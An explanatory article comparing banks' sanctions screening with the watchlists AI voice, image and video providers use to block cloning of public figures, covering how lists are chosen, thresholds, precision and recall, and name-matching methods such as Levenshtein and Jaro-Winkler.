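# Watchlist-based safeguards in generative AI and who they leave unprotected

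## How watchlist screening works in banks and in AI products

A watchlist is a list of identities, and screening is the automated check of each customer, payment or request against that list. Banks have screened names for decades because the law forbids them to deal with certain people. Some companies that sell generative AI (software that produces images, speech or video on request) now run a similar check to stop users from copying the voice or face of a politician or celebrity.

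In *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested an ElevenLabs tool that makes voice clones, synthetic voices that sound like a particular person. The tool blocked clones of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and of Keir Starmer, Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. In *Strengthening and protecting elections*, ElevenLabs describes the safeguard, "No Go Voices", as a block on high-risk voices such as those of officials, candidates and celebrities. If a user uploads a recording of a neighbour who is none of these, this check finds no match, and the tool makes the clone unless something else stops it. The tool did not block every famous voice in 2024 either, since the same researchers cloned Emmanuel Macron, the French president.

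### Sanctions lists and PEP lists

Governments and international bodies publish sanctions lists of people and organisations that banks may not do business with. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps several. The best known is the list of Specially Designated Nationals, whose assets American banks must freeze. The United Nations Security Council, the European Union and the United Kingdom have their own lists. According to *FAQ 5*, OFAC's guidance on checking a possible match, an entry can include aliases, former names, nationalities, passport numbers, dates and places of birth, and addresses as well as a name.

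A list of politically exposed persons (PEPs) serves a milder purpose. PEPs hold prominent public office, which gives them opportunities for bribery, so a bank must check them more closely but need not turn them away. The two kinds of list overlap because many people under sanctions are or were politicians. In the case that follows, this overlap nearly saved a bank from its own mistake.

### The procedure in a bank

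On 6 February 2023, a British citizen under UK sanctions opened a current account at Halifax, a trading division of Bank of Scotland. In *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) describes what happened next in enough detail to follow the procedure from start to finish.

The bank first has to obtain its lists, either directly from the authorities or from a vendor, who merges several lists into one format and often adds foreign-language variants of the names. *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, stresses speed at this step because a newly sanctioned person can keep moving money until the name reaches the screening system. Lloyds Banking Group, which ran compliance for Bank of Scotland, bought a commercial list of PEPs but not a commercial sanctions list.

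Next, the bank cleans the data. A large bank keeps customer records in several systems, and some records have missing fields or names in the wrong order, which makes comparisons less reliable. Software usually puts customer records and watchlist entries into a common form, for example by removing capitalization and punctuation. Staff also decide which fields to screen, such as names, and which to leave out, such as a payment's amount or reference number.

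In customer screening, a bank checks people against the list when they open an account and again at intervals, since either the customer's details or the list may have changed. In transaction screening, it must check the parties to a payment before the money moves.

An exact comparison would miss every misspelling, so most systems use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are. The bank sets a threshold, and the system treats any pair that scores at or above it as a match and raises an alert. If the threshold is 85 out of 100, a pair that scores 91 goes to a reviewer, but one that scores 78 does not. OFAC's public search tool has a slider for setting the threshold. At 100 per cent it returns only exact matches, and at lower settings it also returns names that are close in spelling or sound, as OFAC explains in *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021). OFAC (2014) declines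 to recommend a setting, so users have to choose one based on their own assessment of risk.

Halifax's sanctions screen failed to flag a customer whose UK passport spelled their name differently from the sanctions list. In the passport, the forename had one character changed and one added, the middle name was missing, and the surname had one character changed. The changed characters were common variants when Russian names are transliterated into English. The bank's screen for politically exposed persons (PEPs) raised an alert the next day because the commercial PEP list contained the passport spelling.

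An alert is only a possible match, and a person usually has to decide whether it is a real one. OFAC advises the reviewer to check which list the alert refers to and then compare the whole entry with everything the bank knows about the customer. If only the surname matches, and the birth date and nationality differ, the customer is probably not the person on the list. If the bank knows too little to decide, it can ask for a birth certificate or driving licence. Some banks require a second employee to approve the decision, which the Wolfsberg Group calls four-eye review.

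The review at Halifax began only on 20 February, two weeks after the account opened. The reviewer searched news coverage and correctly found that the customer had been under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had. The bank had no explicit rule requiring staff to refer every possible sanctions connection to the sanctions team, so the account stayed open for another four days and received £75,000. An internal investigation of a related account finally exposed the customer. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) concludes that automation "is not a safety net", but in this case the human check also failed, even though the reviewer had the right name.

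The last step is to block or release the transaction. If the reviewer can reasonably rule out the match, the payment proceeds. A transaction with a confirmed match may also proceed if the authority has licensed it. Otherwise, an American bank freezes the blocked person's property and places any money in a separate interest-bearing account. If the rules forbid a transaction but no blocked person is involved, the bank refuses it. The bank reports blocked and refused transactions to OFAC within ten business days.

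### The same steps in an AI product

An AI provider also needs a list, but usually has to write its own. It prepares the user's input, compares it with the list, scores how similar they are, and applies a threshold to decide whether to block or release the request. It can compare typed names, faces or voices.

Checking typed names is the AI safeguard closest to bank screening. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which documents an earlier image generator, describes a blocklist of specific public figures. Google's image tools have a "Celebrity" filter with one error code for a prompt (the user's typed request) and another for a finished picture, according to its developer documentation. Such filters can wrongly block ordinary names. In a forum post, *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer reported that Google's system refused a prompt for a close-up of "John Smith", with short brown hair and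 a sharp suit, and returned the celebrity code for prompts. This is a single report, and the code identifies the category of the refusal but not the word that triggered it.

Checking prompts for names does not catch every image of a public figure. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced images of public figures whom the user had not named, so OpenAI added a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, to find and remove such images after generation. A name check can also miss a face in a photograph that a user uploads to edit or animate. Google's documentation for its video generator Veo includes an example error message for a rejected image upload, with a support code from the celebrity category.

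A voice tool converts a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice, and measures how close it is to the embeddings of voices on the watchlist. The name the user types, if any, doesn't affect the comparison.

Thresholds work much as they do in a bank. According to *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, Google blocks output that exceeds set confidence scores for certain safety attributes, and customers can ask to change some of the settings. Review differs, because a bank's system holds the payment and sends the alert to a trained employee, while Google's refuses at once and suggests that the user rephrase the prompt. Anyone who suspects an error is invited to "send feedback", so it is left to the user to contest the match.

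Some refusals don't depend on a watchlist. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes models that check the written request, uploaded images and the final picture for policy violations. Such a system could refuse a degrading picture of someone who is on no list, provided the harm is evident from the request or the picture itself. A watchlist check instead depends on the person's identity, regardless of what the user wants to do.

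### False positives, false negatives, recall and precision

Screening can flag someone who is not the listed person (a false positive) or miss someone who is (a false negative). ElevenLabs acknowledges on its *Safety* page that its safeguards may block legitimate users and miss malicious ones. The invented counts below are for a voice tool that receives 10,000 recordings, 100 of them of listed people.

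| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of a listed person | 80 (true matches) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Recording of anyone else | 60 (false positives) | 9,840 | 9,900 |
| Total | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true matches that the system catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that are true matches, here 80 out of 140, or about 57 per cent. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. If the provider raised it here, the tool might catch only 60 of the listed voices but give just 15 false alerts, so recall would be 60 per cent and precision 80 per cent. Banks tend to favour recall. Allen and Hatfield (2025) observe in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* that fuzzy matching allows more false positives in order to reduce false negatives, since a miss may bring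 a penalty and a false alert mostly takes up staff time and delays the customer.

Precision also depends on how rare listed people are. Suppose that only 10 of the 10,000 recordings are of listed people and that the tool errs at the same rates as before. It catches 8 of them and still raises about 61 false alerts, so precision falls to roughly 12 per cent. Banks have this problem because hardly any of their customers are under sanctions.

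The neighbour's voice is among the 9,840. If a fraudster clones it to ask the neighbour's mother for money, the result still counts as correct in the table, because the recording was not of a listed person and the system raised no alert. A tool could have perfect recall and precision and still clone any private individual's voice, because both measure how well a system applies its list, not whether people outside it are harmed.

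### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks keep lists of people to stop, while AI providers keep lists of people to protect. Someone who is on no sanctions list can therefore use a bank freely, but someone who is not on an AI provider's list gets no protection from the safeguard. Failing to recognize a listed person benefits that person when a bank does it, but when a voice-cloning tool does it, the clone may harm them.

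In a bank, the listed person is the customer and may try to avoid a match by using another spelling, an alias or a company. In an AI product, a third party tries to get someone else's name, face or voice past the filter, while that person is absent and probably doesn't know about the request. This weakens the review step, because a bank that doubts a match can ask the customer for a document, but an AI provider that asks for its user's passport can confirm who the user is and still not know whose voice is in the recording.

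Banks usually have more information to check against a watchlist than AI tools do. A bank normally collects a birth date, an address and an identity document when someone opens an account, while an AI tool may have only a one-line prompt or a short clip. The gap is narrower for payments. OpenSanctions, which maintains an open database of sanctioned people, points out in *More than a Technical Problem* that screening may have to rely on only a name and perhaps a country. With so little information, a payment filter can't identify people much better than a prompt filter can, but the bank can often pause and ask for more.

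In both banks and AI products, a watchlist match can be correct even though the activity it flags is permitted. Banks have a more settled way of handling this, through official licences. Google can place a developer's project on an "allowlist" that permits prominent people. But in the forum post *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, one developer described being unable to get an artist's photographs past the filter despite having a signed agreement with the artist.

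Screening is often optional even for banks, and OFAC describes it as something that American firms "may choose to utilize" to comply with sanctions. But banks must comply whether or not they screen. Bank of Scotland processed 24 payments for the sanctioned customer, worth £77,383.39 in total, and OFSI fined it £160,000, half of what it would have imposed had the bank's parent not reported the breach. Liability was strict, so OFSI did not have to show that the bank knew whom it was serving.

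AI providers mostly keep their watchlists voluntarily, and can decide for themselves whom to include and how thoroughly to check. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that British ministers refused calls in the House of Lords to outlaw AI-generated fake video and audio of politicians and candidates, on the ground that nobody can reliably tell what is real. A ban would not have required providers to keep watchlists, but it would have given them a stronger reason to. Existing law offers politicians little protection. In October 2025, when a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to another party, the Metropolitan Police said it did not meet the legal test for a crime.

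## Deciding who goes on the list

An AI provider usually writes its own list, so it has to decide whose voice or face to protect. It can choose the names itself, invite people to ask to be added, or block every public figure it recognises until that person agrees.

### Three ways to fill a list

A provider that chooses the names itself can protect people before anyone has harmed them. Its voice-cloning tool can refuse to clone a presidential candidate who has never heard of the tool. The provider can also concentrate on people whose impersonation would do the most damage, such as candidates in the weeks before a vote. A short list also tends to cause fewer false positives than a long one, because each added voice is another that an innocent user's recording might resemble. The weakness is that a company's staff decide who matters, and they probably know the politics of some countries much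 better than others.

With an opt-out list, the provider allows depictions of everyone except those who object. This leaves the choice to the person with the most at stake, and it keeps the tool open to teachers, cartoonists and anyone else whose subjects don't mind. But the provider treats silence as permission, even though some people who haven't objected may never have heard of the list.

Blocking by default avoids that mistake. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material, as MPR News (2025) reported. If so, blocking material only after they object will let a great deal through. Under a default block, whoever wants to use a likeness has to get permission, and a public figure can still agree. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let people put him in fake videos of him causing a scene on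 an aeroplane and facing the police over a hit-and-run, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. But a default block also stops harmless requests, and the provider still has to decide who counts as a public figure.

### ElevenLabs' "no-go voices"

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received an automated call in a fake Joe Biden voice made with ElevenLabs' software. The company banned the account responsible and in February introduced its list of no-go voices, as the journalist Scott Nover recounts in *Hello?*. Fortune (2024) reported that the company then had 40 employees, five of whom handled content moderation, which may explain why the list began with so few names.

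ElevenLabs described the first version as a block on the voices of candidates "actively involved in presidential or prime ministerial elections", starting with the United States and the United Kingdom. It planned to add "other languages and election cycles". Outsiders could work out who belonged on the list because the company had named the offices and the countries. But the description left out most of the world in a year when, by Nover's count, 64 countries held elections. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate cloned Emmanuel Macron's voice that year and found that other major politicians from the European Union were also unprotected.

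Shortly before the American election of November 2024, ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* described a much broader block, covering "hundreds" of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities. Few celebrities stand for election, so the company was no longer protecting only elections. It also forbade users to mimic any political candidate or elected official, a rule that covered far more people than the block did. American state legislatures alone have more than 7,000 members, most of whom depended on users obeying the rule or on moderators noticing when someone broke it.

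The company's help page, *What are No-Go Voices?*, has changed in the same direction. An older version referred to "political figures", including those in presidential elections in the US and UK, while the current version refers to "prominent public figures". ElevenLabs still plans to extend the safeguard to other languages but has dropped the reference to other election cycles. It also addresses why it doesn't add more voices, saying that it is evaluating additional ones and wants to work with industry partners, but it gives no names or criteria.

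In its statement on the 2026 elections, ElevenLabs says a little more about how the list grows. It draws on internal monitoring, current events, user reports and outside intelligence, and it makes additions "as new election cycles begin". The statement doesn't include the standard a person has to meet, so a mayor or a television reporter can't tell from it whether they qualify. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) offers a form to anyone who believes someone has used their voice without consent, but by then the clone already exists.

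A published list would also show whose voices the tool leaves open to copying, which is a reason to keep the names private, but not a very strong one. Anyone can already test whether a voice is protected by uploading a recording, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did, although they may lose their account because ElevenLabs treats an attempted violation as a violation. The company could also publish its criteria without the names. If it promised to cover every member of a national parliament, for example, the members could check whether it had done so.

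In a letter that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published in April, Senator Margaret Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone a no-go voice it had detected, how many it had stopped in real time, and what success rate it would estimate. The answers would help an outsider judge the block's recall, but her detailed questions about no-go voices didn't include how the company chooses them.

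### OpenAI's opt-out list

OpenAI tried to block all images of public figures in DALL·E 3 and its other early image generators. That changed on 25 March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company stopped blocking images of adults just because they were public figures, and gave them the same safeguards as anyone whose photograph a user uploads. It still sought to block erotic, hateful and some violent images, as well as photorealistic images of public figures under 18. Public figures could also opt out of being depicted at all.

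Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) why the company created a list open to "anyone who can be depicted by our models". Jang wanted the policy to apply equally regardless of status, and the company did not want to be "the arbiters of who is 'important enough'".

This is a fair criticism of a list like ElevenLabs'. An employee who has to choose between a provincial governor and a popular streamer has no principled way to do it. But the opt-out list doesn't remove the judgement entirely. An image model can generally draw a person from a name only if its training material contained enough pictures of that person, so prominence in the training data replaces the staff's view of who is prominent. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) also describes the offer more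 narrowly than Jang did, saying the form is for "public figures". Somebody at the company presumably has to decide whether an applicant is a public figure, and whether they are who they claim to be.

A larger difficulty is that people can't opt out of something they don't know about. They have to learn that ChatGPT can depict them and that a list exists, then find the form, and do the same for every other company with such a list. OpenAI announced the option in a technical document and linked the form from a policy page, and a typical politician reads neither. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, the software developer Simon Willison wondered whether there would be a stampede of public figures opting out under the new rule.

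About two weeks later, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a flood of generated public figures and remarked that Australian politicians seemed to have decided against opting out "or are unaware of" the possibility. This was an impression, not a survey finding, but OpenAI faces the same uncertainty. If a senator never fills in the opt-out form, the company can't tell whether the senator is relaxed about AI pictures or has never heard of the form, and it permits the pictures in both cases. Actors with agents and politicians with press officers are the most likely to hear about the form. A provider could inform more people by writing to them directly, perhaps starting with every sitting member of a legislature.

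OpenAI objected to opt-outs when others proposed letting copyright owners withdraw their work from AI training, warning of "significant implementation challenges", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. The article suggests that blocking particular characters in a finished product may be easier than removing them from training data afterwards. The same would apply to people. For the provider, an opt-out means adding roughly one more entry to a blocklist, while the person depicted has to do the searching and applying.

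It is unclear whether the list still operates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, doesn't mention it, and neither does the September card for Images 2.5. Both describe political, sexual and otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people as violations of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using anyone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and don't mention an opt-out either. OpenAI may well still honour the requests it has received, but a public figure who read only these documents would not learn that they could ask to opt out.

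### Public figures in Sora 2

OpenAI set stricter rules for video. On 30 September 2025 it released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, along with an app for sharing the videos. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the model would not make videos of public figures from a text request, and it would block videos of real people in general unless they had agreed through a feature called "cameo". To appear in videos, users recorded their own face and voice and then chose who else could use them.

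*Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) reports that the app had a million downloads in less than five days. Users soon found large gaps in the rule and made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Other videos showed Martin Luther King stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police or making racist remarks. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes these videos and the families' reactions. Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. following a request* reports that Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, questioned why developers didn't show the care they would want for their own families.

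Users also generated videos of living people, including the actor Bryan Cranston, without his consent. Cranston took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October the union, OpenAI, Cranston, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations and said it had strengthened its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. It also promised to deal quickly with complaints. The signatories backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress that would ban unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness.

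Accounts of the original default differ. In the joint statement reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), the parties said that OpenAI had required performers to opt in from the start. Michigan Public reported that the app allowed likenesses by default until Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an opt-in after the launch. The system card from launch day supports the joint statement for living people, so in Cranston's case a sound rule seems to have failed. Two agencies had meanwhile opted their clients out of Sora 2, which should have been unnecessary for likenesses under an opt-in rule.

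OpenAI defended depicting the dead, citing "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" in a joint statement with King's estate on 16 October. It nevertheless paused videos of King and said that the representatives or estates of other figures could ask for the same. OpenAI thus required consent to depict living public figures but allowed depictions of dead ones unless someone opted out on their behalf. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that the company didn't make clear who would count as a public or historical figure, or whether families would have to apply one by one.

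Some American states give heirs legal control over a dead celebrity's likeness. In California, an estate keeps that control for 70 years after death, according to Michigan Public, and Bernice King, Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter, said that some states allow up to 100. Historical figures who died before the period these laws cover, or who left nobody to act for them, have no one to ask that they be added to the list.

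OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the product ended on 26 April. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on business products, and notes that downloads had fallen 45 per cent by January. The dispute over likenesses doesn't appear to have been the main cause. The rule on public figures had barely changed by then. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published a day before the announcement, still promised to block public figures except those who had enrolled themselves, as *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) had.

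### Risk and bargaining power

AP (2026) judged that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures "only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union". The order of events supports this. Before the launch, OpenAI already had the rule that should have protected Cranston. After a union and two agencies became involved, it said it had strengthened its safeguards. King's estate had a legal claim to his likeness, and Bernice King is a lawyer who runs a well-known institution. Someone with the same complaint and no organisation behind them might have waited longer, although there is no way to tell how much longer from cases that nobody reported.

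Risk better explains how ElevenLabs' list began. A call faking President Biden's voice had just told voters to stay at home, and another fake candidate could have reached thousands more in a single evening. Yet the company covered only two countries at first, although the danger extended beyond them. Fake audio of a Slovak politician, who seemed to boast about rigging the vote and raising the price of beer, also spread widely before an election there. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) mentions it alongside the Biden call. ElevenLabs seems to have responded to the risk that had put its own name in the American news.

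Under either explanation, few ordinary people would be listed. Hassan's letter describes fraudsters who took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families in calls that victims said imitated their relatives' voices. No provider would have listed those relatives. But bargaining can help people who took no part in it. OpenAI's agreement with the union concerned the copying of voices and likenesses in general, so an actor with no agent may have benefited from stronger safeguards if the system could recognise that actor.

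When OpenAI relaxed its image rules in March 2025, The Decoder observed that rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI imposed fewer restrictions, which could put pressure on OpenAI to match them. Google, by contrast, blocks celebrities as a category in its image tools and can exempt approved developers. Being on one company's list therefore does little to protect a public figure from a user willing to switch to a more permissive product.

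### Who falls just outside

A list of "prominent" figures omits local candidates. The head of the voice-security company Pindrop, whose researchers examined the Biden recording, warned in Fortune that voice cloning can make people believe they are hearing local politicians as well as national leaders. Voters in a council election may be easier to fool, because they seldom hear the candidates speak and there are fewer reporters to correct a fake.

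A criterion based on office would work better here than one based on fame. LANDR's *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* forbids users to impersonate any political candidate or elected official. This is a rule for users, not a technical block, but a provider could build a list on the same principle. Election authorities publish the names of candidates, and banks already buy commercial lists of politically exposed persons from many countries. An image tool could use these names directly, though it would also refuse innocent people who share them. A voice tool would also need a reliable recording of each person, which would take a great deal of work for thousands of council candidates.

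Even a complete list of candidates would miss people around them. Nover mentions the Indonesian presidential candidate Anies Baswedan, who was harmed in 2024 by a fake recording of a political backer scolding him. The backer would not have qualified under ElevenLabs' original criterion, even in a country the list covered.

Journalists have a similar problem. Audiences trust a broadcaster's voice, and anyone can collect hours of clean recordings of it. Nover needed only 12 minutes of his own speech and a $22 subscription to make a convincing clone of his voice. ElevenLabs may count some well-known presenters as "other widely recognized figures", but probably not a regional radio reporter.

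People who become famous overnight are missing from the list until the provider notices them, because nobody announces that, for example, the witness in a viral video is now a public figure. Banks can add a new name to their sanctions lists at once because a sanctions authority publishes it. The delay has been a bigger problem for voice tools than for image tools, because a voice tool can clone a person as soon as a recording exists, while an image model has usually had to learn a face in training. That difference may be shrinking, since ChatGPT Images 2.0 can use live web searches when it makes a picture.

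Some platforms let people in this middle group apply for protection. According to Biometric Update, YouTube is extending its likeness-detection tool to every creator in its Partner Program, and creators can ask for the removal of any copies of their likeness they find. Membership is at least a criterion people can check, but it suits people who make a living from video better than it suits a local councillor.

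### Satire and news

Adding someone to a list also stops users from caricaturing them. Providers are most likely to list presidents and candidates, the people whom the public has most reason to mock and criticise. OpenAI gave this as a reason for ending its old block, which had also prevented educational and historical uses. Jang argued that companies easily imagine the worst thing a tool could do but rarely consider what people lose when it refuses them. An opt-out list also lets politicians block ridicule as easily as fraud.

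A block can also restrict the listed person. Nover notes that Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, used an AI voice to deliver a campaign address from prison. ElevenLabs says it has helped lawmakers to "reclaim their voices". A list with no exceptions would prevent both uses, and would also stop news organisations from dubbing a president's speech into another language in the president's own voice. LANDR forbids the impersonation of politicians even with their authorisation.

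Bernice King replied that many of the videos of her father "never rose to the level of free speech" and were simply foolishness. That is hard to turn into a rule, because much satire is foolish. A more workable reply is that satire seldom needs the audience to believe it is real. The Biden call could do harm only because some voters might take it for Biden. A provider could therefore allow an obvious cartoon of a president and refuse a realistic video of the same scene. In *Feature Request*, an artist who posts as tong-118 asked OpenAI for a similar rule, which would exempt traditional fine art but keep the limits on photorealistic pictures of public figures. OpenAI's current ban on uses that "could confuse authenticity" makes a similar distinction.

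A satirical drawing can be recognizable as a drawing, but a good voice clone sounds real even when it is used for a joke, and someone can share the clip without its context. The case for a long list is therefore stronger for voices than for pictures. A satirist whom one tool refuses can also hire an impressionist or use another tool. Switching tools would be harder if the main providers all adopted the same list, and ElevenLabs has said that it wants to extend its safeguards with industry partners.

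A test based on deception would not have satisfied the King family. Probably few viewers believed that King robbed a grocery store, and his daughter objected to the indignity of the videos whether or not they fooled anyone. She also pointed out that her father was never an elected official. A provider could use that distinction to let his family refuse every depiction, but let a serving president refuse only those that might deceive.

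## Matching names that are spelled differently

Once a name is on a watchlist, the software has to recognise it however a customer or user writes it. Regulators publish some of the mistakes that banks and other companies make in sanctions screening, so outsiders know much more about how name matching fails in finance than in AI products.

### Why exact comparison fails

A computer that looks for exact matches treats two names as different if even one character differs, so it doesn't connect "DMITRY KOVALEV" with "Dmitry Kovalev", or "Jean-Luc" with "Jean Luc". Some records put the surname first, and many leave out middle names. Nicknames change more than a character or two. *Adaptive Name Matching in Information Integration* (Bilenko, Mooney and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a man who appears as both "William Jefferson Clinton" and "bill clinton".

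Transliteration, writing a name from one script in another, produces the most variants. Russian names have several accepted spellings in Latin letters. Arabic script leaves out many vowels, and people supply different ones when they write Arabic names in English. Different Chinese names can become identical in Latin letters because many characters share a spelling. *A tool set for the quick and efficient exploration* describes news-analysis software that found more than sixty variants of some names in one year.

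People also change their names. OpenSanctions imagines an emigrant whose records read "Mohammed Al-Fulan", "Mo Alfolan" and "Mike Fuller". A program might connect the first two by their spelling, but it could connect "Mike Fuller" only if someone had recorded the change. OpenSanctions once tried to choose one official form for every name but gave up, and now assumes that a person can have many equally valid names.

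### Normalisation, and how Apple missed "SIS DOO"

Normalisation means putting names into a common form before comparing them, which removes many trivial differences. In their study for the US Federal Reserve, Allen and Hatfield converted names to lower case, deleted punctuation, split each name into words and expanded common abbreviations, such as "ltd" to "limited" and "intl" to "international". They used 17 such replacements for organisation names and 37 for street addresses.

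Apple paid $466,912 in 2019 to settle a case that this step would probably have prevented. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019*, Apple had distributed apps since 2008 for SIS, a Slovenian software company. On 24 February 2015, OFAC put SIS and its majority owner on its sanctions list under a law against drug trafficking. Apple screened its app developers against the new entries the same day and found no match. It later explained that its tool had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. In Slovenia, "d.o.o." marks a limited liability company, much like "Ltd" in Britain.

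The two names become identical once software lower-cases them and deletes the full stops. Replacing each full stop with a space instead produces "d o o", which still doesn't match, so even this simple step needs testing. Apple had other chances to notice the match. The address in its records was the same as the one on the list. Apple also had the owner's full name, but as an "account administrator", and it screened only people recorded as developers.

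Over the following months, SIS transferred its apps to two other companies, one of which was formed a few days after the sanctions. Apple staff did not review the transfers or screen the parties again. Apple identified SIS in February 2017 using an improved tool. It then stopped paying the account that SIS had held, but for several more months it kept paying the other company that had taken over some of the apps. Apple made 47 payments in all and collected $1,152,868 from customers who downloaded the apps. It has since set its tool to handle capitals, spelling variations and each country's company suffixes, and it reviews the settings every year.

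Normalisation can also introduce errors. For example, a rule that expands "St." to "street" will turn "St. Mary's Lane" into "street Mary's Lane". Allen and Hatfield expect the method to work less well on personal names, which have fewer recurring abbreviations, and on names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the languages most common on OFAC's lists. A bank needs fuzzy matching to match "Kovalyov" with "Kovalev", because a table of abbreviations can't convert one spelling to the other.

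### Edit distance

The best-known score is the Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965. It is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one name into another, where a change can insert, delete or replace a character. A program finds it by working through the two names from the left. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one name and the first j characters of the other, then

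d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1 and d(i−1, j−1) + c

where c is 0 if the two characters at those positions are the same and 1 if they differ. The starting values are d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, since turning a name into nothing means deleting every character. To get a score between 0 and 1, the program usually allows for length:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ number of characters in the longer name)

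Suppose a watchlist contains the invented name "Dmitry Kovalev", and the person's passport reads "Dmitrii Kovalyov". Turning "Dmitry" into "Dmitrii" takes two edits, and turning "Kovalev" into "Kovalyov" takes two more. The longer version has 16 characters including the space, so the similarity is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75.

Another customer, who has nothing to do with the listed man, is called Dmitry Kovalenko. His forename is identical and his surname needs three edits to match. His full name also has 16 characters, so its similarity is 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81. This is higher than the listed man's score, so any threshold that stops Kovalyov also stops Kovalenko. At a threshold of 0.80, the bank stops Kovalenko and lets Kovalyov open an account. At 0.75 it stops both, and at 0.85 it stops neither.

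Kim and Yang (2024) point out in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* that Levenshtein distance gives every substitution the same weight, although some sounds and letters are much closer than others. In Russian, "-ev" and "-yov" can be the same surname ending, while "-enko" belongs to a different surname. The formula misses this distinction because it compares only characters.

Edit distance also heavily penalizes changes that a reader hardly notices. "Kovalev Dmitry" has a similarity of 0 to "Dmitry Kovalev", because turning one into the other takes 14 edits and each has 14 characters. If the list includes a patronymic, the Russian middle name formed from the father's first name, and the passport leaves it out, "Dmitry Sergeyevich Kovalev" and "Dmitry Kovalev" score only 0.54.

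### Jaro-Winkler

Researchers developed the Jaro score for matching census records, and William Winkler later modified it to favour names that begin alike. van Gennip, Hunter and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised record matching with noisy and incomplete data*, count two characters as matching if they are the same and their positions differ by no more than half the length of the shorter name. If m is the number of matching characters, a and b are the lengths of the two names, and t is half the number of matching characters that are out of order, the Jaro score is

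J = ⅓ × (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m)

Winkler's version adds a bonus for the number of identical characters at the start, p, which he capped at four:

JW = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

"Dmitry Kovalev" and "Dmitrii Kovalyov" have 12 matching characters, all in the same order, so J is about 0.87. Both start with "Dmit", and the bonus raises the score to 0.92. "Dmitry Kovalenko" has the same opening and 13 characters that match "Dmitry Kovalev", so it scores 0.95, and the stranger again ranks above the listed person. The prefix bonus is useful when people tend to get the beginning of a name right, but here it raises both scores.

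The scores are also higher than the edit-distance scores for the same names, so a bank can't use the same threshold for both methods. A change within one tool can also affect results. The US Treasury's public search page combined Jaro-Winkler with a phonetic code (OFAC, *Sanctions List Search Tool*). In January 2021 OFAC added another algorithm and recommended that users repeat any earlier tests (OFAC, *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search*, 2021).

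### Matching by sound

A phonetic code replaces a name with a short label for its pronunciation, and the software compares the labels. Soundex, an old and widely used code, keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, stopping after three. Consonants that sound similar get the same digit, so B, F, P and V all become 1, while L becomes 4.

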